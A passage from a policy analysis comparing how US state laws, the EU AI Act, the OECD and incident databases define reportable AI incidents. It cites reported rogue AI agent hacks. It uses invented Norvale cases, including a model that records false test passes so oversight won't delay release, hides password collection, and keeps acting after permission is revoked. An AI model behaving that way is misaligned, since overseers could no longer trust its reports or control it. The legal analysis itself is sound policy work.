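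All three laws allow a developer to amend its report, and the first report can be brief. This partly answers the usual objection to 72 hours, which is that a developer may not understand a complicated failure in that time and will file an inaccurate report. The European Union addresses the same problem with deadlines that vary according to the harm.

### What a report contains

California and New York require their reporting systems to collect four things:

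- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Illinois's reporting system must include all four, but the sentence listing what a developer's disclosure "shall include" omits internal use. The agency will presumably ask about it on its form anyway.

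Internal use matters because companies often run their most capable models on their own work before releasing them. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that these models sometimes have fewer safeguards than public ones. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice an incident during internal use, so if the answer to the last question is yes, officials know that the report may be their only source.

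A developer does not have to attach logs, identify the cause, estimate how likely the event is to recur or describe what it has done to prevent a recurrence, though an investigator would want all of these. Norvale could meet the four requirements in a single paragraph, which would be hard to check without supporting evidence. The statutes set minimum contents, so the agencies may be able to ask for more on their forms.

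The second item also assumes that the developer has decided the incident qualifies, since it requires reasons why. It makes no provision for an event that might qualify on one reading of the statute but not on another. A cautious developer can still report such an event and explain its doubts. A developer that decides the event doesn't qualify has no duty to record its reasons or send them to anyone.

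### Who classifies the event

The developer first decides whether an event is reportable, and that decision stands unless someone challenges it. None of the reporting sections includes a procedure for the state office to overrule a developer's decision not to report, or a way for a developer to request a ruling in advance. DIGIT could clarify doubtful terms by regulation. In a disputed case, the Attorney General would have to seek a penalty for failure to report, and a court would decide whether the event had met the definition.

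The practical justification for this arrangement is that the developer knows its model and holds the evidence, while an agency with few staff could not classify every unusual log entry at every company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to disclose evidence and empowering government bodies to verify it. For incident reports, that power to verify is weak. California's reporting section lets officials review, forward and summarise a report, but does not let them demand logs, interview employees or require a fuller account. New York's section does not give DIGIT those powers either.

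The Attorneys General have investigative powers of their own, but they need some reason to use them. They could get one from:

- a report from a member of the public
- a whistleblower
- a victim's announcement or a news story
- a report that the same developer filed in another state
- a discrepancy between what a large developer has told the state about risks from internal use and what later comes to light.

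Anyone can use the reporting systems, including customers, patients, outside researchers and a developer's own staff. But members of the public are asked for the same information as developers, including why the event qualifies. A patient injured by an infusion pump knows the date and the injury, but probably not whether the model ignored an order or whether its developer trained it with enough computing power for the law to apply. The agencies must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

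Illinois will add yearly audits of large developers from 2028. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which is much more than any state office gets from an incident report. Morrison Foerster describes the audit as covering compliance with the act's framework requirements, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor who checked how a company identifies incidents might still find one that the company had wrongly failed to report.

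The financial incentives to report a doubtful event are modest. Suppose a large developer thinks officials have a one-in-twenty chance of learning about an unreported incident. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $50,000, and less if a court might accept the company's reading of the definition. Damage to its reputation could cost much more, but that risk also depends on somebody finding out.

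KQED reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an automated attacker had breached its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned of that classification because the victim had noticed the attack and announced it. If a model misbehaved only inside its developer's own systems, there would be no outside victim to notice and announce it.

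After the state gave its answer, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, so it may reveal more about an incident than the reporting law would have. Two days after the suit, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent verification of companies' safety work.

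### Confidentiality, sharing and the yearly reports

Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. This should make developers more willing to file when they are unsure, because competitors and journalists can't get the reports through a records request. But the reporting sections do not make a report privileged in court, so a developer may worry that an injured person's lawyers will obtain its explanation of why the event was a critical safety incident.

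Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from comparing what companies report. If one developer files a report about a falsified log and another decides that a nearly identical event doesn't qualify, no researcher can point out the inconsistency. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's reports can go to the governor and members of the legislature, possibly with redactions for what companies describe as trade secrets.

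The agencies themselves could make the comparison if they shared reports, and the three laws differ on this:

| State | Who gets the report first | Who else may get it | Confidentiality concerns when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| New York | DIGIT | Other governmental entities, at DIGIT's discretion | DIGIT "may consider" them |
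| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | General Assembly, governor, federal government, "appropriate State agencies" | Officials must "strongly consider" them |

Of the three states, only Illinois has every report go directly to the official who can seek penalties. In New York, DIGIT must consider sending reports to the Attorney General but can decide not to. New York's wording on recipients is the broadest, since "other governmental entities" easily includes another state's government. California's and Illinois's references to state agencies may mean only their own.

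If a company reported an event in New York but not in Illinois, sharing reports between the states could expose a doubtful classification. Illinois officials could then ask why 72 hours had passed without a report there. Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for such exchanges, which would not need new legislation. The proposal makes some sense because DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Sharing would not help, however, if the developer had not reported the event to anyone.

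The yearly summaries are even less likely to provide a check on a classification. They cover only incidents that officials have reviewed, so they leave out events that developers decided not to report. They might also leave out reports that officials reviewed and judged not to qualify, although those would show where the definition is unclear. New York and Illinois let their agencies add any other information relevant to the safety of frontier models, so those agencies could describe borderline cases. California's reporting section has no such provision.

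California has not yet published any figures on the reports it has received. Its first summary is due on 1 January 2027, a year after the duty to report took effect. The state's listing for that summary, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing so far.

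## The European Union's serious incident

The American state laws define a reportable event largely by what happened to a model or what the model did. The European Union's AI Act defines it by the harm that followed. Under Article 3(49), a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is a "serious incident" if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
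- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- an infringement of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. It also doesn't require that anyone lost control of the system or that the system deceived its developer, so an ordinary mistake with bad enough consequences can qualify. But as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the definition is based primarily on realised harm and leaves out near misses.

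The scope of the definition depends heavily on what "serious" and "indirectly" mean. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described many of the terms as undefined or vague, and reported broad industry criticism of the confusion they cause. The Act also doesn't define "incident" on its own. Draft guidance from the European Commission and a Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose models fill some of the gaps.

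### Two duties and their dates

The AI Act uses the term "serious incident" in two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on them. Under Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" without undue delay. They report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

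One event can involve both duties. Suppose the infusion pumps that ignored a nurse's order were in a hospital in Lyon, and the overdoses seriously harmed two patients. Norvale, the invented developer, provides the model, so Article 55 applies to it. The company that sells the pump controller provides the system, so it would come under Article 73. For medical devices, however, Article 73 would require the company to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Separate EU legislation covers reports of injuries from medical devices.

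In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most of their providers' obligations. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

The regulation's explanation of the delay does not mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and under the timetable in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the Act's remaining provisions generally apply from that day. Providers of high-risk systems are therefore formally required to report serious incidents already, but the duty probably covers no systems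 until December 2027, because the regulation postponed the rules that make a system "high-risk".

Some systems may stay outside Article 73 even after that. A provider that put a type of system on the market before the new dates can keep selling it without additional obligations as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

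The Digital Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Article 73 normally requires providers to report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. If the same company developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the report will usually go to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to a national authority.

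The EU did not postpone Article 55, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Article 55 is therefore the duty that matters for a frontier developer in December 2026.

### The Commission's draft guidance

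The European Commission published its draft guidance for comment on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed the Digital Omnibus two months later, and it appears not to have published a final version by December 2026. The draft is unfinished, with bracketed ellipses where more examples should go.

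The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes reports under Article 55. But both articles use the same definition of "serious incident", so the draft is useful evidence of how the Commission might read the term for general-purpose models.

On causation, the draft asks whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have happened without the incident or malfunction. If it would not have, or probably would not have, the causal link exists. The draft gives four examples of indirect causation:

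- A system misreads a medical image, and a physician who relies on it makes a wrong decision that harms the patient.
- A system classifies a patient as low-risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable, and a lender refuses the loan.
- A recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain.

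In each example, a person or organisation acts on the system's output before the harm occurs, and that decision does not break the causal chain. New York's terms "results in" and "causing" do not settle whether such a decision would break it. The draft covers harm only if users followed the system's intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes harm due to unexpected user errors, such as a doctor reading a correct result from the wrong patient's file.

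The draft also suggests how bad each kind of harm must be. The last column below gives examples that would probably fall short.

| Kind of harm | What the draft counts as serious | Probably not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Hospitalisation, temporary impairment of a body function, or a psychological disease that impairs daily functioning | A bruise |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption that threatens lives or disrupts social and economic activity, and that is irreversible, for instance because operators must rebuild a facility | A one-day blackout with no lasting damage |
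| Fundamental rights | Significant interference with rights on a large scale | A single unfair rejection |
| Property | Damage that leaves the property unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price | A dented machine that still works |
| Environment | Contamination, or long-lasting damage to habitats, water, air or soil | A small spill that workers clean up the same day |

The property test differs most from New York's. If a faulty system wrecked a €40,000 delivery robot beyond use, the damage would far exceed the 5% figure, while New York counts property damage only as part of catastrophic risk, which requires more than $1 billion in damage. The draft is not entirely consistent about how much the amount of damage matters. It describes the amount as not decisive, but a footnote recommends that assessments of seriousness generally take monetary value into account. A provider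 could cite the footnote to argue that the loss of one robot is too small to count as serious.

There is a stronger objection to the Commission's reading of fundamental rights. Article 3(49) requires the other harms to be serious, but not infringements of rights obligations. The Commission adds that requirement because the duty covers only serious incidents and a wider reading could send authorities too many reports that need no action. This aim is sensible, but the words "on a large scale" come from the draft, not the Act. They also fit poorly with the draft's own example of one person who is refused a loan. The refusal doesn't harm anyone's health or damage property, so if it counts at all, it must count as an infringement of rights, and it affects only one person.

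A disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible to count as a serious incident. If a malfunctioning system cut power to a country for three days and engineers then restored it, the disruption might not qualify, though the event would still be reportable if somebody died as a result. Providers have only two days to report an infrastructure incident and may not know by then whether the damage is permanent. The draft tells them to submit an initial report in that case.

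Article 73 also requires a provider to investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. New York's reporting section does not require an investigation or the preservation of evidence.

### How the Code of Practice applies the term to models

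For general-purpose models, the most detailed text is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the EU commissioned under the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's working groups, wrote the chapter. Companies choose whether to sign the Code. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

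Article 3(49) refers to an AI "system", whereas Article 55 regulates "models". To deal with the mismatch, the Code bases the deadline for the first report on what the involvement of a signatory's model directly or indirectly led to.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
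| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A signatory must report even if it only suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", which resembles New York's reasonable-belief trigger. Article 73 sets almost the same deadlines for high-risk systems, but it lacks the five-day category and adds a two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several member states.

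New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than every European deadline except the one for infrastructure. If a model that has escaped control causes a death on 1 March and its developer learns the facts that day, the developer must report to New York by 4 March and to the AI Office by 11 March. The European deadlines are outer limits, because Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay. The Code has no equivalent of New York's requirement to warn of imminent danger within 24 hours.

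The European report is much fuller, which partly justifies the extra time. New York asks for four items. A signatory's first report under the Code must cover seven:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material that shows the model's involvement
- the company's response
- anything the company recommends that the authorities do.

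If the company doesn't yet have some of this information, it records what is missing. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must also include an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

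The Code also expects companies to look for incidents outside their own logs. Signatories review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and they tell users and other companies how to report problems. If a model's weights are stolen, this search could find a victim the developer would otherwise never hear about. New York's reporting section doesn't require companies to search for incidents in this way.

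Two other provisions reduce the burden on companies. A signatory may combine similar serious incidents that happen within the reporting period into one report, as long as it meets the first incident's deadline. The AI Act also allows codes to exempt smaller companies from some reporting commitments, which New York's law does not.

### Whether a cybersecurity breach needs a victim

The five-day category is the Code's most important addition, because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches or model weights. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration broadly to include access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or the model itself. The definition does not require that anyone be harmed afterwards.

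It is unclear whether a breach of this kind is reportable on its own. On the wider reading, signatories have promised to report every serious breach that involves their model. On the narrower reading, the Code only sets deadlines for reporting events that already qualify as serious incidents under Article 3(49). A theft of weights would then be reportable only if it led to a death, serious property damage or another listed harm, and the five-day category would only shorten the reporting deadline.

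The glossary supports the narrower reading because it gives definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act precedence over competing interpretations, and Article 3 defines "serious incident". Supporters of the wider reading can point to the table of deadlines, which lists a cybersecurity breach alongside deaths and damage as if it were a harm in itself. The Code also calls for "purposive interpretation" focused on systemic risk, and a stolen model that nobody can monitor is a clear example of such risk.

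A third argument is that the theft is serious harm to property, which would bring it within the Act's own wording. Model weights can be worth a great deal of money, but a thief who copies them leaves the originals working, so under the draft guidance the property has not lost its use. The argument is stronger if the thief deletes or corrupts the weights.

Suppose an intruder copies Norvale's weights and no injury follows. Article 44-B clearly does not require a report. In Europe, a signatory to the Code that did not report the incident would be relying on a glossary clause over the plain meaning of a category that names the event. The wider reading, which would require a report, is safer for a company to follow. It is also probably what the drafters intended, since the glossary's broad definition would otherwise have little effect. A company that has not signed the Code has a stronger argument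 for not reporting, because only the Act binds it.

OpenAI formally reported its models' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September 2026 that the company had not filed a formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, a public software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes the law as not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

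The AI Office can look beyond a company's own account. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents, but the office could question the companies without first settling that dispute. The reporting sections in California and New York provide no power to question companies in this way.

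### What happens to near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". It uses near misses in three ways, none of which involves reporting a near miss on its own.

A signatory must consider near misses when it identifies a model's systemic risks. It must also reassess its safety framework if near misses involving its own or similar models are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. When it reports a serious incident, it must include any patterns from its monitoring that are connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

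The AI Office may therefore learn about a near miss late, or only indirectly. If the reassessment leads a company to change its framework, the office gets access to the new version and a log explaining the changes within five business days. If the company decides no change is needed, the office may hear nothing until a similar failure hurts someone. In the warehouse example, suppose the model keeps moving loads after its supervisor revokes permission but doesn't hit anyone or anything. The European rules would require Norvale only to address the failure in its internal risk assessment. New York's incident definition would not require even that.

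### The European and New York texts compared

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier comparison of California's law with the AI Act. The comparison found that "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in the European rules. New York's law defines both terms the same way, so its definitions also lack a direct European counterpart. The table compares the texts element by element.

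| Element | New York's critical safety incident | The EU's serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models, above 10^26 operations | Under Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; under Article 73, high-risk systems of any size |
| What the model must do | Fit one of four listed events | Be involved in any incident or malfunction that leads to a listed harm |
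| Number of victims | One for stolen weights or loss of control; a figure of more than 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk | One |
| Severity of injury | Any "bodily injury" for stolen weights or loss of control | Death or serious harm to health |
| Mental harm | Unclear | Included if serious, according to the Code and the draft guidance |
| Property | Only through catastrophic risk, with a figure of more than $1 billion | Serious harm, with no fixed sum in the Act |
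| Environment | Not listed | Serious harm |
| Fundamental rights | Not listed | Infringement of obligations that protect them; only on a large scale, according to the draft guidance |
| Critical infrastructure | Not listed separately | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Causation | "Results in", "causing" or "materially contribute", depending on the clause | "Directly or indirectly leads to" |
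| Risk without harm | Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not in the Act; possibly cybersecurity breaches under the Code |

The European definition is wider in most rows, but not all. If a model escapes control and causes a small cut, that is a "bodily injury" in New York but not serious harm to health in Europe. The two texts also differ on the warehouse worker who developed a panic disorder after a pallet narrowly missed him. Whether New York covers him depends on a disputed reading of "bodily injury". His condition probably meets the European test, which includes serious psychological disease, because he can no longer work.

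The breadth of the European definition burdens developers. Suppose 100 million people use a model, and each year one in a million suffers serious harm that would not have happened without the model's bad advice. The developer would have 100 serious incidents a year to find and report, most of them involving private conversations and victims it has never met. It would miss many. The academic article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions whether authorities and companies can assess the threshold of seriousness uniformly. Under New York's list, the developer would have far fewer incidents to report from the same model, and could usually tell more easily which events qualified.

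### One event for each law

A collision between two aircraft can be reportable in Europe but not in New York. In the earlier example, Norvale's model gave an air traffic controller a wrong altitude, the controller accepted it, and 300 people died in the resulting collision. Under the AI Act, the wrong calculation is a malfunction because the system did not perform as intended. It led to the deaths indirectly, through the controller's decision, just as a misread scan can harm a patient when a doctor relies on it. A company that follows the Code would have ten days to report the model's involvement to the AI Office.

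The same collision is not reportable in New York, because an ordinary error under human supervision fits none of the four events. If the model's figure had been correct and the controller had mistyped it, the EU would probably not require a report either, since the draft guidance excludes unexpected user errors.

In the opposite case, Norvale discovers the deception in time. The company is preparing a filter to block questions about making pathogens, and it uses its own model to test the filter, in an exercise that nobody designed to provoke deception. The model finds that the filter lets dangerous answers through, but it records passing results so that the company's oversight program won't delay the release. An engineer notices the discrepancy the day before the filter goes live.

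New York requires a report of this event. The model used false records against its developer to subvert a control. There is a strong case that this materially increased catastrophic risk, because the failure could have given users expert-level help with a biological weapon. Norvale would have 72 hours from learning the facts to file the report.

The AI Act doesn't require a report, because the false records have not killed anyone, harmed anyone's health or rights, or damaged anything. The Code's cybersecurity category doesn't cover the episode either, since the model used access that Norvale had given it and the weights stayed where they were. The Code defines deception as model behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, explicitly including behaviour that evades oversight, but it sets no reporting deadline for deception. Norvale would treat the episode as a near miss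 and consider whether its safety framework was still adequate. If the filter had gone live and someone had used the model's answers to make a pathogen that killed one person, the European duty to report would apply from the moment Norvale learned that its model was involved.

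## Definitions used by the OECD, incident databases and voluntary commitments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, published its definitions of AI incidents in May 2024, two months after the European Parliament adopted the AI Act's text. The OECD modelled them on the European Union's definition of a serious incident, but they are broader and not legally binding. Public databases of AI incidents have their own definitions, which are also broader than New York's in most respects, though a few of the events that New York counts would be hard to fit into them.

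### The OECD's five terms

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a review of more than 30 standards, frameworks and laws. It defines an incident as an event that has caused harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly cause it.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
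| Serious AI incident | A death, or a serious form of one of these harms; a disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |

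The OECD's definition of a serious incident closely follows the EU's, but adds harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property law. It also requires violations of rights to be serious, which the text of the AI Act does not.

The threshold for an ordinary AI incident is much lower, and any injury meets it, including psychological harm. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property, while hate speech and disinformation can count as breaches of fundamental rights. The system doesn't have to be in use yet, because training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright. New York's definition covers these events only if they also meet one of its four limbs.

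The OECD's wording also allows an accumulation of smaller incidents to count as a serious one, which is partly why Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "event, circumstance or series of events". In the earlier example of a million attempted frauds a year, New York would measure each fraud separately against its $1 billion figure, while under the OECD's terms the frauds together could be a serious AI incident.

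Near misses count as hazards, and so do some dangers that have not yet produced any event. If a filter meant to block questions about nerve agents has never worked at Norvale, the invented developer, it is a hazard even before anyone asks such a question. The theft of Norvale's weights is probably a serious hazard from the day it happens. "Could plausibly lead to" is a low threshold, since almost any capable model could plausibly injure someone. Perset and Aranda partly address this by explaining that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, rather than simply AI models in general, but they don't specify how likely the harm must be.

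They also leave each jurisdiction to define "serious". The definition of a disaster has no casualty figure, and whether an event qualifies depends on where it happens. A cyberattack that closes one hospital might overwhelm a small island but not a large city with ten others. New York's threshold of more than 50 casualties is the same everywhere, which makes it easier to apply but less sensitive to the effect on a community.

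### A reporting form that grades events

In March 2025 the OECD published a standard set of questions for incident reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others. Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

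- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm.

The person reporting rates severity by choosing one of the five OECD terms or "other", so the same form can be used for a near miss or a disaster. New York's law instead requires the report to include an explanation of why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and it has no lower category for events that don't qualify.

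The two approaches also treat causation differently. Someone using the OECD form can describe the AI system as a direct cause, a contributing factor or something that failed to act, among other options. If Norvale's model gave bad advice that a doctor followed, the company could record the model as a contributing factor. Under New York's law, the company's lawyers might first have to decide whether a contribution satisfies "results in" or "causing", and the answer could determine whether the company files a report.

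The OECD form has weaknesses as a record of frontier incidents. The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are all optional. None of the 29 questions directly covers whether the developer was using the model internally, which New York requires reports to state. Submitters grade severity themselves, so a victim and a developer may grade the same event differently.

The framework sets out what information to collect, but not who must provide it or by when. Perset and colleagues intend it to complement national reporting schemes, and governments can make more of the questions mandatory. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor at the time found events by scanning reputable news outlets, and the OECD planned to test the framework by opening the monitor to public submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* retains the 2024 definitions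 of both terms.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of AI failures and misuse run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit. Its editors define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, turn this into five questions:

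1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help cause the event?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

To judge causation, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system does not have to be the only or main cause. Harm can be modest, such as an unjustified account suspension, but ordinary inconvenience is not enough.

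An event counts as a near harm only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system prevented it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

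Under this test, it is an incident if a nurse unplugs an infusion pump before the extra doses reach anyone, but probably not if the pump's own dose limiter stops them. This distinction keeps routine safety stops out of the database, though it can depend on where an editor draws the boundary of the system. The guide's definition of an AI system may include human operators and organisational workflows, so an engineer whose job is to check a model's logs might count as part of the system or as an outside factor.

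The AI Incident Database puts dangers that have not yet led to a qualifying event into a separate category, "issues". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to align this category with the OECD's hazards. The match is imperfect because the OECD treats every near miss as a hazard, while the database treats near harm as an incident. For example, the database lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident, but the OECD would call it a hazard if nobody was hurt. Totals from the two sources are therefore not directly comparable. Schwab and colleagues cite figures showing that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

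The editors have also had to decide how to count recurring failures, a question New York's statute leaves open. They can record a repeat as a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. This works less well when the harm is hard to divide into separate incidents. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. It is unclear when the incident began or ended, or whether the harm to each family was a separate incident. A reporting law would face the same difficulty, and a deadline and possibly a penalty would depend on the answer.

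### The AIAAIC repository

The other large public collection is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so an entry may concern a dispute about a company's conduct instead of an accident.

Sidhu and colleagues quote AIAAIC's 2025 definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and must cause harm or have the potential to. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes an earlier version that did not mention harm.

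Agarwal and Nene examined six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and concluded that three might not be incidents under other definitions. Two were about Adobe training on images from competitors' models and OpenAI training on YouTube videos. They found that the third, about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-generated introductions, did not meet an older OECD definition. The OECD's 2024 definition would cover the two training cases if the companies had infringed copyright, but the journal papers would still be hard to fit under it. A fourth entry, about ChatGPT producing gibberish, would probably fail the AI Incident Database's test unless the gibberish had caused someone a real problem.

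The requirement that an event become public is the most important difference from the state reporting laws. If Norvale's model falsifies a log and the company deals with it quietly, the event is outside AIAAIC's definition, but it could be a critical safety incident in New York. The AI Incident Database has a similar limit in practice because its editors need a public source, so neither collection can replace reports from developers, however broad its definition. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that the most common sources were American and British news outlets.

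### Why databases can use wider definitions

A public database can include a doubtful event with little harm. Editors can label a claim as alleged, add a correction, merge duplicates or remove the entry, and no company pays a fine for disagreeing with their classification. Editors can also revise the criteria as they meet new cases. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive" and bases decisions on "a growing rule set". Atherton and McGregor let editors depart from the guide when following it strictly would make a record less accurate.

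Atherton and McGregor can let an editor decide whether an engineer was inside or outside the system, but a reporting statute needs more stable wording because a developer has to know in advance what it must file. If New York penalised companies for failing to report every "near harm", a court would have to settle that question before deciding whether the company had broken the law.

New York's civil penalty weakens the case for narrow statutory wording, because it applies to failing to report an incident, not to having one. A company can therefore protect itself by filing when it is unsure. The main burden of a wide definition is then the time companies spend identifying and reporting events and officials spend reading the reports. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by attaching penalties only to clear or serious cases. A database with a wide definition also has drawbacks, since an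 entry can damage a company's reputation and many trivial entries would make the important ones harder to find.

Researchers who design reporting systems may prefer a wide definition because they want to learn from failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes harm and near misses in its working definition, and lists uses for incident reporting such as discovering new risks, evaluating safeguards and pricing insurance. An insurer might want reports of thousands of small events to estimate how often a system fails, while an emergency agency might prefer a few reports of events that need a quick response. As of July 2025, the article found no consensus definition of an AI incident.

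The table applies three of the definitions to earlier examples and one new case, assuming that each event has become public.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse unplugs a disobedient pump before it harms anyone | Hazard | Incident, as near harm | Not reportable |
| An intruder copies Norvale's weights by ordinary hacking, and nobody is hurt | Probably a serious hazard | Probably an issue at most | Not reportable |
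| Norvale's model hides that it is collecting passwords for a power grid, and an engineer notices in time | Probably a serious hazard | Unclear, because the engineer may be part of the system | Reportable |
| An air traffic controller accepts a model's wrong altitude, and 300 people die | Serious incident | Incident | Not reportable |
| A company infringes copyright by training a model on an artist's pictures | Incident | Probably outside its scope | Not reportable |

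Although the database defines incidents broadly, its editors require an AI system to have helped cause the event, and in the case of the stolen weights, the AI model is what the thief took. The guide excludes a similar case in which ordinary access controls, not AI, exposed data held by a company's AI program. It also warns editors not to count an event merely because someone collected data to train AI, so the copyright case probably falls outside the database's scope.

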